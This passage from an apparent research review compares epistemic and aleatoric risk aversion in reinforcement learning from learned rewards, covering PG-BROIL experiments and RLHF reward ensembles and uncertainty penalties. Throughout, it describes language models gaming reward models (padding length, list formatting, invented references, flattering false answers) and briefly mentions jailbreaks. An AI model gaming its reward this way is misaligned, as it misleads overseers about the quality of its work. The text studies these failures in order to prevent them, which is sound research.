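| Low (0 in the calculation) | −500 | avoids it almost entirely and takes a longer path |

The value is already negative when λ is below 0.99. The robot may still cross at lower λ because a detour lowers the return too. Training was also imperfect, since the policy trained with λ = 0 was supposed to maximise CVaR but had a lower CVaR, and a lower mean, than the one trained with λ = 0.2. At low λ, the robot trained with entropic risk cut across the edge of the region, while the one trained with CVaR stayed out.

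The third test uses Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm that moves its tip to a target. A red region on the table gives a bonus of 2 with 80% probability, a penalty of 2 with 10% probability, and nothing otherwise. The mean is 1.4 and the CVaR at the paper's tail fraction of 0.1 is −2, so if we ignore any effect on reaching the target, entering the region is worthwhile when λ is above 0.59. The arm entered less often as λ fell.

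"An 80% chance of a bonus" could also mean that the bonus is drawn anew at every step. A hundred steps in the region would then earn 140 on average and about 118 in the worst tenth of episodes. PG-BROIL instead treats the three cases as reward hypotheses, so the same case holds at every step and the worst tenth earns −200. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes a related distinction between learning how rewards themselves vary and having a posterior over the parameters of a reward function.

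### Tests with learned rewards

In the other three tests, the agent learns its reward from a few preferences between demonstrations. PG-BROIL and Bayesian REX both use the Bayesian REX posterior, but Bayesian REX maximises only the mean reward. Preference-based reinforcement learning (PBRL) fits the single most likely reward function. The other methods are GAIL, RAIL and behavioural cloning, which copies demonstrated actions. In TrashBot, these three were given only the preferred demonstration from each pair.

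TrashBot is a robot that should pick up litter in a white area and stay out of the grey area around it. The task had three preference pairs. Javed and colleagues trained each method with ten random seeds and tested each trained policy in 100 episodes of 100 steps.

In the second test, the Reacher arm had five preference pairs from a setting in which the red region was never near the target. In the new setting, the target moved around and the region sometimes blocked the way. This test used three seeds, each with 100 episodes of 200 steps. The table gives means and standard deviations:

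| Method | TrashBot: litter collected | TrashBot: steps in grey | Reacher: steps in uncertain region | Reacher: steps at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 ± 1.8 | 2.7 ± 6.2 | 11.3 ± 27.4 | 39.9 ± 62.3 |
| GAIL | 2.2 ± 1.5 | 3.7 ± 9.9 | 2.3 ± 1.7 | 5.1 ± 13.0 |
| RAIL | 1.1 ± 1.2 | 2.2 ± 6.9 | 2.1 ± 1.2 | 4.6 ± 27.0 |
| PBRL | 2.6 ± 1.5 | 1.2 ± 2.7 | 28.4 ± 37.7 | 16.8 ± 30.4 |
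| Bayesian REX | 1.6 ± 1.3 | 1.2 ± 1.7 | 13.5 ± 35.0 | 94.5 ± 70.1 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 ± 0.5 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 1.7 ± 7.2 | 102.0 ± 60.5 |

The third test used the Atari game Boxing, with three preferences between runs of a poorly trained player. The score is hits landed minus hits received. PG-BROIL averaged 23.9 ± 13.5 over three seeds, while the other five methods averaged between −15.0 and 1.7. The mean and most likely reward functions both emphasised landing hits, so agents trained on them stayed close to the opponent and ignored the risk of being hit. PG-BROIL also had to do well under reward hypotheses that penalised being hit.

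Comparing PG-BROIL with Bayesian REX best isolates the effect of epistemic risk aversion, because both methods start from the same posterior. The effect is clearest in Reacher, where the demonstrations contained no evidence about the red region, so its weight ranged from −1 to +1 across the hypotheses. The mean weight happened to be positive, and the Bayesian REX agent often entered the region. The PG-BROIL agent mostly stayed out and spent about as many steps at the target as the Bayesian REX agent did.

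How badly the risk-neutral agent does in this test depends partly on chance. If the prior treats positive and negative weights alike and the data are uninformative about them, the true posterior mean is zero, but the average of a finite sample can be positive or negative. If it had been negative, the risk-neutral agent would have avoided the region too. A hedging agent has the advantage of not depending on the sign of that average, but three seeds are too few to estimate the size of this advantage.

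The TrashBot numbers are more striking but harder to interpret. The posterior had 20 reward functions and the tail fraction was 0.05, so the CVaR was the return under the worst one. With λ = 0.8, PG-BROIL gave that reward function 24% of the weight and each of the others 4%. Many of the reward functions put a negative weight on being in the white area, so a robot that sat there doing nothing would score badly under them. The mean reward function gave roughly equal weights to being in the white area and picking up litter, so Javed and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian REX agent had only a weak incentive to collect litter.

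The mean reward gave only a weak incentive to collect litter. Suppose that the white area and litter both have a weight of 1 and the grey area has a lower weight. A robot that idles in the white area for 100 steps earns 100, and one that also picks up eight pieces of litter earns 108. The best policy under the mean reward is therefore to stay in the white area and collect as much litter as possible, which is what the demonstrator wanted. Bayesian REX probably did poorly more because it had trouble finding that policy in training than because its goal was wrong. Javed and colleagues similarly think that PBRL got stuck in a local maximum. Hedging may have helped in TrashBot mainly by making litter a larger part of the training signal.

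### Does RAIL's caution explain its failure?

Javed and colleagues attribute RAIL's poor result in TrashBot to its focus on aleatoric risk under one reward function. Comparing RAIL with GAIL, the method it extends, can test this explanation. *RAIL* (2017) notes that the two are the same in the risk-neutral case, so if aleatoric caution were the cause, GAIL should do well.

It doesn't. GAIL collected 2.2 pieces of litter and RAIL 1.1, both far below 8.4. In Reacher, GAIL spent 5.1 steps at the target and RAIL 4.6. Risk-neutral Bayesian REX spent 94.5 steps there, so the gap between RAIL and a method with no risk aversion is about nine-tenths as large as the gap between RAIL and PG-BROIL in that test. RAIL spent only 2.1 steps in the uncertain region, which isn't evidence of useful caution either, because its arm rarely reached the target.

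Differences in data and reward learning better explain most of this. GAIL and RAIL reward the agent for resembling the demonstrations, whereas the preference methods learn what made one demonstration better than another. One of the preferred TrashBot demonstrations circled the litter without picking any up, so a good imitator would sometimes do the same. More training helped GAIL only a little, and it collected 3.3 pieces of litter after 16.4 million steps, 82 times as many steps as in the main comparison.

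RAIL does not hedge against a wrong discriminator, and adding aversion to aleatoric risk did not improve on GAIL in TrashBot. But TrashBot has little randomness to guard against. The robot moves deterministically, and the main random event is where a new piece of litter appears after the robot picks one up.

The choice of λ also favours PG-BROIL. The reported results use the λ that performed best in TrashBot (0.8) and Boxing (0.3), but an agent that doesn't know the true reward could not choose λ this way. Reacher used a λ of 0.15, so no single value produced all three results. Javed and colleagues also found that λ had little or no effect on behaviour when the tail fraction was 0.2 or more.

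In a second set of TrashBot results, apparently with the same amount of experience, PG-BROIL collects 9.2 ± 2.2 pieces of litter but spends 2.0 ± 5.9 steps in the grey area, compared with 0.1 in the main results. Its advantage in collecting litter therefore seems reliable, but its near-perfect avoidance of the grey area does not.

### A cleaner test

A fair comparison of the two kinds of risk aversion would use one posterior and one training algorithm, and change only what the risk measure applies to. PG-BROIL already computes the numbers this requires. At each update, it scores every episode under every hypothesis, as in this example with two equally likely episodes and two equally likely hypotheses:

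| | H1 | H2 | Return under the mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode 1 | 14 | 4 | 9 |
| Episode 2 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Expected return | 8 | 6 | 7 |

A risk-neutral agent maximises the overall mean, the 7 in the corner of the table. With a tail fraction of 0.5, aleatoric CVaR is the lower number in the right-hand column, 5, and epistemic CVaR is the lower number in the bottom row, 6. Joint CVaR is the average of the lowest two of the four inner cells, 2 and 4, which is 3. Nested CVaR takes the worse episode under each hypothesis, again 2 and 4, and then the lower of these, 2. The experimenter could train one agent on each score, keeping the network, the number of episodes per update and the number of seeds the same.

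The environment should offer a choice where the objectives favour different actions, like the earlier one between the lottery, the shortcut and the safe action. The randomness should come from the transitions, because ordinary demonstrations reveal little about random rewards. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that an expert who maximises expected return reveals only the expected reward.

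Static CVaR over luck can require knowledge of the reward collected so far, so every agent should receive the same running totals of reward, one for each hypothesis. The same tail fraction can mean very different amounts of caution under different objectives, so the experimenter should try a range of settings for each objective and choose among them without looking at the true reward. The test should include some true rewards drawn from the posterior and others missing from it, since hedging is designed to protect only against rewards in the posterior.

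No published experiment with a reward posterior seems to do all of this, though several come close. The nearest is the driving test by Löhr and colleagues, where the chance of a crash is unknown. The short route crosses three hazardous cells, and about 27% of drives along it end in a crash, or about 10% per cell if the cells are equally dangerous. The short route is still better on average than the safe detour. With three observations of each cell, there is a 39% chance that the data contain no crash.

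The agent that was cautious only about luck took the short route while data were scarce. A risk-neutral agent always took it, and an agent that also considered other plausible crash probabilities never crashed. Löhr and colleagues did not test an agent that was cautious about the probabilities but neutral about luck, though their decision rule includes one as a special case. This agent would avoid the short route while the probabilities were uncertain. Once enough data had shown that the route was better on average, it would take it and crash in 27% of drives. It would therefore fail when data were plentiful, unlike the agent that was cautious only about luck, which failed when data were scarce.

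*A Model-Based Solution to the Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Coordination Problem* (2023) replaced an epistemic penalty with an aleatoric one for comparison. The epistemic penalty usually did better, but the uncertainty was about the dynamics and the environments were deterministic.

Other work varies only how cautious the agent is about reward hypotheses. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) represented uncertainty about the reward with an ensemble of neural networks and trained agents on tasks in which the cautious behaviour was increasingly hard to guess. Their method, k-of-N, samples N reward functions and improves the policy on the k under which it does worst. With k = N the agent is risk-neutral, and a smaller k makes it more cautious. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) extends this to settings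 where the agent may never see the reward in new states.

For small samples, the ratio k/N is not equivalent to a tail fraction. The shortcut from the earlier example has a CVaR of −40 at a tail fraction of 0.1, but its return under the worst of 10 sampled hypotheses averages only −19, because some sets of 10 contain no bad hypothesis. Its return under the worst 10 of 100 averages about −33. An experiment that compared k-of-N with aleatoric CVaR, both set to 10%, would therefore make the two agents differently cautious.

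The label "aleatoric" also needs checking. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* lowers rewards when an ensemble of value networks disagrees and when human annotators disagree, and reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking. It calls the annotators' disagreement aleatoric, but this is noise in the evidence about the reward, not randomness in the return. The method also assumes that large reward errors occur where one of these two kinds of disagreement is high. If the networks and annotators all agree on a wrong reward, the method does not lower it.

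*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* may be a good starting point for the full test. Its learner receives only comparisons between trajectories, some with the preference reversed. It passes a reward estimate and a set of plausible rewards to a planner that maximises static CVaR. An experimenter could keep the learner and vary how the planner uses the set of plausible rewards.

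### When the choice makes no difference

In some environments, even a careful test could not show whether the kind of risk aversion changes what is learned. The relevant conditions are easy to confuse, because a condition that makes one kind of risk aversion irrelevant can leave the other fully active.

Epistemic risk aversion stops affecting the agent's choices once the posterior is concentrated enough. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* mentions normal distributions as a convenient way to update beliefs about rewards. Suppose an agent starts with a weak prior and observes an action's reward n times, each with normal noise of standard deviation 10. Its uncertainty about the mean reward then has a standard deviation of 10/√n. At a tail fraction of 0.05, epistemic CVaR subtracts 20.6/√n from the estimated mean, which is 20.6 after one observation and 2.1 after a hundred.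 If a safe action is worth 1 less on average, the agent prefers the noisy action after about 425 observations, as a risk-neutral agent would. An agent using aleatoric CVaR for a single use of the action still subtracts 20.6, however much data it has, and chooses the safe action.

**Hypotheses that agree on the best policy** have the same effect. If one policy has the highest expected return under every hypothesis, no other policy can have a higher epistemic CVaR, whatever the tail fraction. The hypotheses can still assign that policy different values. For example, they might differ only in scale or, if episodes have a fixed length, in their zero point. TrashBot is close to this case, since much the same behaviour is best under any hypothesis that ranks white above grey and gives litter a positive weight.

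In a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, aleatoric risk aversion doesn't change the best policy, because a deterministic policy gets the same return every episode and its CVaR therefore equals its mean. Random starting states don't change this if the agent can see where it starts, since a policy that earns the most from each starting state has both the highest mean and the highest CVaR. A neural network may still have to do worse from some starting states to do better from others, and the risk measure can then affect which ones it favours. Random exploration also makes returns vary during training, so an aleatoric penalty can change how the agent learns even when it wouldn't change the best policy.

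When both kinds of caution are irrelevant, the objectives all select the same policies. They also agree, even when both kinds of uncertainty are large, if one policy is at least as likely as any alternative to exceed any given level of return, under each hypothesis and under the mean reward function. A delivery robot has such a policy if one street is shorter, has less random traffic and contains nothing that the demonstrations left out.

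## How is the distinction handled when a language model is trained on a learned reward?

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. To turn it into an assistant, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train the model to imitate good responses. People then compare pairs of its responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred response a higher score. The usual formula for the chance of each preference is the one in Bayesian REX, with the score of a response in place of the reward along a trajectory. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to maximise

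$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here x is a prompt, y is the response, r is the reward model's score and π_ref is the language model before this last stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the response probabilities have moved from those of π_ref, and η sets how strongly this movement is penalized. Best-of-n sampling is a simpler alternative that leaves the language model unchanged. It generates n responses and returns the one with the highest score.

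Either way, the reward model is a proxy for human judgement. With enough optimisation, the score can keep rising while the quality people would see in the responses starts to fall. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

The transitions are deterministic, because each new state is the text so far plus the token just written. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from which prompt arrives and from the random choice of tokens, while epistemic uncertainty concerns the reward function. The people who compared responses to train the reward model also disagree with each other, and researchers differ on whether that disagreement is aleatoric or epistemic.

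### Avoiding the worst text under one reward model

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, apply CVaR to the scores of sampled responses. For each prompt, they maximise the average score, after the KL penalty, of the worst fraction *a* of responses. The language model receives *a* as an extra input, so a user can choose the level of caution after training without retraining the model. During training, each prompt is paired with a randomly drawn *a*, and a second, small network predicts the CVaR threshold for that pair. This is aleatoric risk aversion, because a single reward model scores every response.

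The tests covered writing positive film reviews, non-toxic continuations and harmless answers. The main results are for a model with 70 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. The model was trained at tail fractions of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and was tested at the values in between. On the harmfulness task, its CVaR at 0.2 was 8.54, compared with 8.58 for a model trained only at 0.2.

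Their results for models with one fixed level, which use an earlier algorithm called RA-RLHF, give a better idea of what caution did:

| Task | Worst 20%, trained at 0.1 | Worst 20%, trained at 0.9 | Worst 80%, trained at 0.1 | Worst 80%, trained at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 8.48 | 5.57 | 9.14 | 8.74 |
| Positive reviews | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Avoiding toxicity | −0.105 | −0.292 | −0.086 | −0.094 |

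Training for the worst tenth improved the worst fifth of responses in every task. It seems to have made results worse only in the reviews, where the decline was smaller than the differences between random seeds. On harm, the model trained this way also did better on the worst 80%, which is close to what the other model was trained to maximise. This should not happen if each model had fully optimised its own objective.

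In fact, they should not differ at all. Liu and colleagues apply CVaR to the score after the KL cost:

$$G(x,y) = r(x,y) - \eta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The policy with the highest average G is well known:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\eta}}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting π\* into G gives η log Z(x), which does not depend on y. For example, take two responses that score 2 and 0, with equal probability under π_ref and η = 1. Then π\* gives them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and G is 1.43 for both. Since all responses to a prompt have the same G, the CVaR of G equals its mean at every tail fraction. No other policy can do better, because CVaR never exceeds the mean and π\* already has the highest mean.

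A perfect learner would therefore reach the same policy whatever its tail fraction. The differences in the table must come from factors this calculation omits, such as limited training, a small network or approximations in the algorithm. A risk measure still matters in practice because it determines which failures training concentrates on.

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha et al., 2025) introduced RA-RLHF, an algorithm that trains on whole batches at first, so that the model learns what good text looks like, and then gradually drops the higher-scoring episodes until it trains on the lowest-scoring ones. Many of these come from hostile or toxic prompts, so much of the risk comes from which prompt the model receives. With GPT-2, RA-RLHF scored higher than ordinary RLHF overall, and its lead was largest on the worst prompts.

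This caution also doesn't ensure that the text makes sense. In one of the paper's sample outputs, the prompt is a review that calls a film awful and its plot stupid, and breaks off after "The acting". The RA-RLHF model continues "was fantastic and I loved" and goes on to praise the film. The result no longer makes sense as a review, but the sentiment classifier that serves as the reward model gives it 0.69, compared with −1.50 for the ordinary RLHF continuation. Because the classifier measures sentiment, the sudden change of opinion counts as avoiding the low-reward tail.

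Liu and colleagues acknowledge that optimising a learned proxy can produce superficial improvements, and they also had a separate language model judge the responses. On the harm task, this judge never preferred the original model's responses to the risk-conditioned model's. This result makes it less likely that the gains exist only in the reward model's scores, but the judge could share some of the reward model's mistakes.

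Very rare failures are a problem even if the reward model scores them correctly. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning usually samples directly from the language model, which may seldom produce low-reward text. If a terrible response has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a batch of 500 samples has only a 5% chance of including one. Such responses also make up only a thousandth of the worst tenth of the model's responses, so CVaR over that tenth gives them little weight unless their scores are extremely low.

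### Lowering the score when reward models disagree

A designer who suspects that the reward model is wrong can train several and lower the score of any response on which they disagree. Two common rules for K reward models are the minimum and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement:

$$R_{\min} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{pen}} = \bar R - w\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2$$

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives both from the entropic hedge:

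$$R_{\text{ent}} = -\eta \log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_i e^{-R_i/\eta}\Big)$$

This is the entropic risk measure with β = −1/η. It approaches the mean as η grows and the minimum as η shrinks. For normally distributed scores, it equals the mean minus 1/(2η) times the variance, which also suggests a value for w. The paper uses the same η here as in the KL cost, although it notes that the two serve different purposes and need not be equal. The paper contains no experiments.

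The table gives the scores of three reward models for three answers to the same question, with η = 1 and w = 0.5:

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty | Entropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 5, 6, 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.67 | 4.69 |
| Supported by invented references | 10, 9, 2 | 7 | 2 | 0.67 | 3.10 |
| Padded out into a long list | 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If only the first two answers are available, the mean selects the one with invented references. The other three rules select the correct answer, because a low score from one reward model is enough to change the choice. The variance penalty is too large, since the resulting score of 0.67 is below the lowest score any of the models gave. When the padded answer is available, every rule selects it, because the reward models agree on its score.

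Reversing the signs in the entropic formula gives η log of the average of e^(R/η), which is 9.21 for the invented references, more than their mean. *A Unifying Lens* derives this optimistic version from a Bayesian argument and the pessimistic one by adding an adversary. Uncertainty about the reward therefore doesn't justify caution by itself. Optimism is useful if the learner can still ask for feedback, because trying things that might be good shows whether they are. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* combines caution about luck, using CVaR, with optimism about which reward function in its plausible set is true.

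These rules do not quite match epistemic CVaR, because the minimum uses the worst reward model for each response separately. In the earlier choice between X and Y, flipping a fair coin had an expected return of 5 under either hypothesis, but the minimum would score both actions 0. This extra pessimism resembles the step-by-step rule that worked well in Lavaland. Taking the minimum for each response also leaves the rest of the training code unchanged, because each response still gets a single score.

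The reward's zero point is a problem here, as it was for BROIL, because comparisons between responses to the same prompt do not determine it. If one reward model scores everything 10 points lower than the others, the minimum always comes from that model, and the ensemble is no better than that model alone. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

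### How well reward ensembles worked

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic test in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They followed an earlier design by Gao and colleagues, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces the human judges. Their gold model, with 7 billion parameters, labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. They then trained five proxy reward models on these labels, differing only in their random seeds. In some runs they reversed 25% of the labels, because human annotators disagree at about that rate.

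With best-of-n sampling and up to 12,500 responses per prompt, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's rewards still led to over-optimisation, but taking the minimum or penalising variance did not. With reinforcement learning, these two pessimistic rules reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL weight of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

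Eisenstein and colleagues at Google used human preferences instead of a gold model and got a less encouraging result. They pretrained five T5 models with different seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models per task and size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but when two reward models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time.

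Members with different pretraining therefore made better ensembles. In a summarisation task, summaries chosen by best-of-n with such an ensemble beat the original model's 90% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. This compares with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining, like those Coste and colleagues used, and 85.3% for the average single reward model. Averaging the members' rewards usually worked about as well as any other way of combining them, and the researchers found that taking the lowest reward was worse overall. So most of the benefit came from averaging several models, and extra pessimism added little.

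They also found errors that no ensemble corrected:

| Task | What changed during training |
|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | Answers in list form rose from about 8% in the preference data to about 50% |
| Summaries of online posts | Length doubled, and so did the longest stretch copied from the post |
| Factually consistent summaries | Summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers |

The reward models all scored each change as an improvement, so comparing their scores gave no warning. The preference data favored these changes weakly at most. For instance, people slightly preferred longer summaries, and all the reward models extrapolated this preference to lengths far outside the data. A lower tail fraction or a larger penalty would not have helped, for the same reason that epistemic CVaR does not protect against errors when the posterior omits the true reward.

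Random errors are a problem for pessimism too. Suppose five judges mark answers to maths problems, and each is independently wrong 20% of the time. Taking the lowest mark rejects 67% of correct answers, because at least one judge marks them down. A majority vote accepts 94% of correct answers. It also accepts about 6% of wrong answers, whereas the minimum accepts almost none, so the better rule depends on whether it is worse to reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one.

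*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a method, ROSA, that spreads the policy over the answers that are best under at least one plausible reward function, in proportion to each function's weight. When the researchers trained a small language model on maths problems with an ensemble of noisy judges, ROSA was more robust to the noise than ordinary training or pessimistic ensembles. Spreading the policy hedges across many users or attempts, but it would be a poor choice if one of those answers were dangerous.

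### Measuring distance from the data

Eisenstein and colleagues explain the shared errors by noting that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data. One remedy is to measure how unfamiliar a response is. Suppose that the last layer of the reward model computes a weighted sum w·h of features h, and that only w is uncertain. If its posterior is normal with mean m and covariance matrix S, the score of a response has

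$$\text{mean} = m\cdot h, \qquad \text{variance} = h^{\top} S\, h$$

If the data contain little information about a feature, the posterior over its weight stays wide, and doubling the feature quadruples its contribution to the variance. A response with far more list formatting than anything in the data would then get a large penalty, whereas five networks that had all learned to reward lists would give it no penalty.

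*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) covers more of the network. The method adds a small set of trainable weights to the pretrained reward model and finds their most probable values. It then approximates the posterior around those values with a normal distribution, which is wider in directions where changing the weights hardly worsens the fit. The pretrained weights stay fixed, so the posterior cannot include uncertainty about what the network learned in pretraining, where Eisenstein and colleagues found the most useful diversity.

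*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) subtracts a penalty from the reward based on the distance between a response's features and the average features of the original model's responses. It measures this distance relative to how much each feature normally varies, and interprets the penalty as pessimism about epistemic uncertainty. Such a penalty can catch exploits that every reward model scores highly, but it also penalizes good answers written in an unusual way.

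Another reason to look beyond ensembles is the extra memory and computation they require, which *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) criticises. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) takes its uncertainty estimates either from an ensemble or from prompting a language model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a separate uncertainty function on school-level maths problems and subtracts its output from the score in best-of-n sampling. The researchers then test this penalty on harder maths and on unrelated reasoning tasks, where the responses are unlike those the function was trained on.

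*RewardUQ* (2026) compares uncertainty-aware reward models in one framework and finds that the best method varies from case to case. The comparison deliberately leaves out training a language model, so it tests the quality of the uncertainty estimates but not whether they prevent reward hacking.

### Scores that are unreliable in both directions

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the influence of an uncertain score, whereas pessimism always lowers the score itself. The method builds on GRPO, a popular training algorithm that generates a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the standard deviation. In the paper's example, a user asks for a brief tip. A brief, useful answer scores 8, while a long one full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20. The group average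 is 9, so training discourages the useful answer (with a normalized score of −0.15) and strongly encourages the long one (+1.66).

One method uses a reward model that predicts quantiles of the score instead of a single number. When the quantiles are far apart, the algorithm treats the score as unreliable and gives that response less weight. Unlike a pessimistic penalty, this doesn't make the language model more or less likely to produce the response. The researchers who proposed the method report less reward hacking on three preference datasets.

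The paper treats the interval's width as a sign of epistemic uncertainty in the reward model, but this is questionable because quantile regression learns how much the labels vary for similar responses. This variation remains however much data the reward model has. The guarantee that the interval contains the true reward also assumes that new responses resemble those in a held-out calibration set. Reinforcement learning moves the language model away from such responses, and the paper's example is an unusual response. The interval may still be wide for that response, but the theorem does not ensure this.

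### When people disagree

The reward model of Pan and colleagues belongs to a family that predicts a spread of scores for each response. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) proposes using such a spread for risk-aware training, in which the language model learns from the low end. The predicted quantiles look like the return distributions of an aleatoric agent, but their spread comes from the labels. They describe a single, finished response, so neither the prompt nor the choice of tokens can cause the spread.

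*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examines two datasets of human disagreement and finds that people often fall into clusters or opposing camps rather than differing slightly around an average. An average score may then describe nobody's opinion. Pan and colleagues' guarantee for individual responses also assumes that the scores have a single peak, which may not hold when opinions are divided this way.

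Different causes can produce the same spread. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists ambiguous wording, subjective interpretation and differing values as possible causes besides error. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that some annotators have no preference to report, so their disagreements do not always reflect conflicting values. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, group such causes as "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's labels but is not an input to the reward model.

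They prove that an ordinary reward model deals with hidden context by ranking each response by its average chance of winning a comparison. Voting theorists call this the Borda count. It takes no account of how much each person cares. Their example is an assistant for college applicants, whose users are mostly well off and have no use for information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. With made-up values for each group, the problem looks like this:

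| Response | Low-income students (20%) | Other students (80%) | Mean | CVaR at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pell Grant information | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Other advice | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The grant information has the higher mean, but 80% of users prefer the other advice, so the reward model scores that advice 1.39 higher. Judging each response by the low end of its true values does not help the poorer students either, because the worst fifth for the grant information consists of people who find it useless. If we measure regret against the best response for each student, the other advice has a regret of 9 for low-income students, and the grant information has a regret of 1 for the others. The worst fifth is then −9 for the other advice and −1 for the grant information, so a cautious assistant would mention the grant. As with BROIL, which people the caution protects depends on the baseline used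 as zero.

Siththaranjan and colleagues had more success with a conflict between two sets of instructions. They used a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. Their method, distributional preference learning, predicts a distribution of values for each response, which is wider where the two standards conflict. Many jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, exploit this conflict. Suppose that complying with a jailbreak scores 6 for helpfulness and −4 for harmlessness, while refusing scores −1 and 2. Complying has the higher mean, 1 against 0.5, but refusing has the better low end, −1 against −4. In their experiments, judging responses by the low end of their distributions greatly reduced how often the preference model scored the jailbroken response higher.

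The same rule gives worse results when the spread in scores is noise. For example, careful readers might score a technical answer 7 and hasty readers score it 1, while everybody scores a vague answer 4. If half the readers are hasty, judging by the low end of the scores favours the vague answer, even though the careful readers are right. Better labelling would fix this problem, which pessimism only hides. If the spread reflects differences in values, pessimism favours responses that no large group strongly dislikes. That may be sensible for dangerous requests, but on contested political questions it rewards evasive answers.

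This is why the label for annotator disagreement is in dispute. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) calls a reward model's predicted variance aleatoric and the posterior over its weights epistemic. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) credits Lou and colleagues with modelling aleatoric uncertainty through a predicted distribution and epistemic uncertainty through an ensemble. The division makes sense for training a reward model, because more labels of the same kind shrink only the epistemic part, but neither part is randomness in the return.

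The distinction again depends on whether the same unknown fact affects every episode. If users want different things, each conversation draws a new user, and the gains and losses even out across conversations, though not for a user who is always in the minority. If the developer has one standard in mind and half the annotators misunderstood it, the mistake repeats in every conversation, so epistemic caution is appropriate. If the user could supply the missing fact, such as their income, the assistant can ask.

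Preference data may not show which response people disagree about. Suppose that 84% of annotators prefer response A to response B, and opinions are normally distributed. A's scores could have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while everyone gives B a score of 0. Or everyone could give A a score of 1, while B's scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In both cases, 84% of annotators would prefer A. At a tail fraction of 0.05, A has a CVaR of −1.06 in the first case, so a cautious agent picks B. In the second case, B has a CVaR of −2.06, so the agent picks A. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this type of ambiguity by adding coarse quality labels for individual responses.

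### Spread across several goals

Developers often score a response on several goals, and the scores can differ even when nobody is uncertain. *RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) penalises this spread so that a high score for correctness doesn't make up for a serious failure in safety or formatting. It combines the scores with a soft minimum, which is approximately the mean minus a variance penalty, so the formula is nearly the same as the one used to penalise disagreement in an ensemble. A response that scores 9 for correctness and 1 for safety then ranks below one that scores 5 for both.

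In tests with up to 17 reward signals, the method scored 0.254 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, while an earlier way of combining rewards scored 0.207. The researchers work at Apple, but the paper does not describe how Apple trains its products. The result supports balancing known goals, but it should not count as evidence for either epistemic or aleatoric caution.

An answer scores low on any of these goals only if an annotator or a reward model detects a fault in it. If a flattering but false answer pleases every annotator, and every reward model learns from those annotators, the scores are high and close together. CVaR over text, a penalty on ensemble disagreement and the low end of the annotators' opinions would then all fail to penalize the answer.
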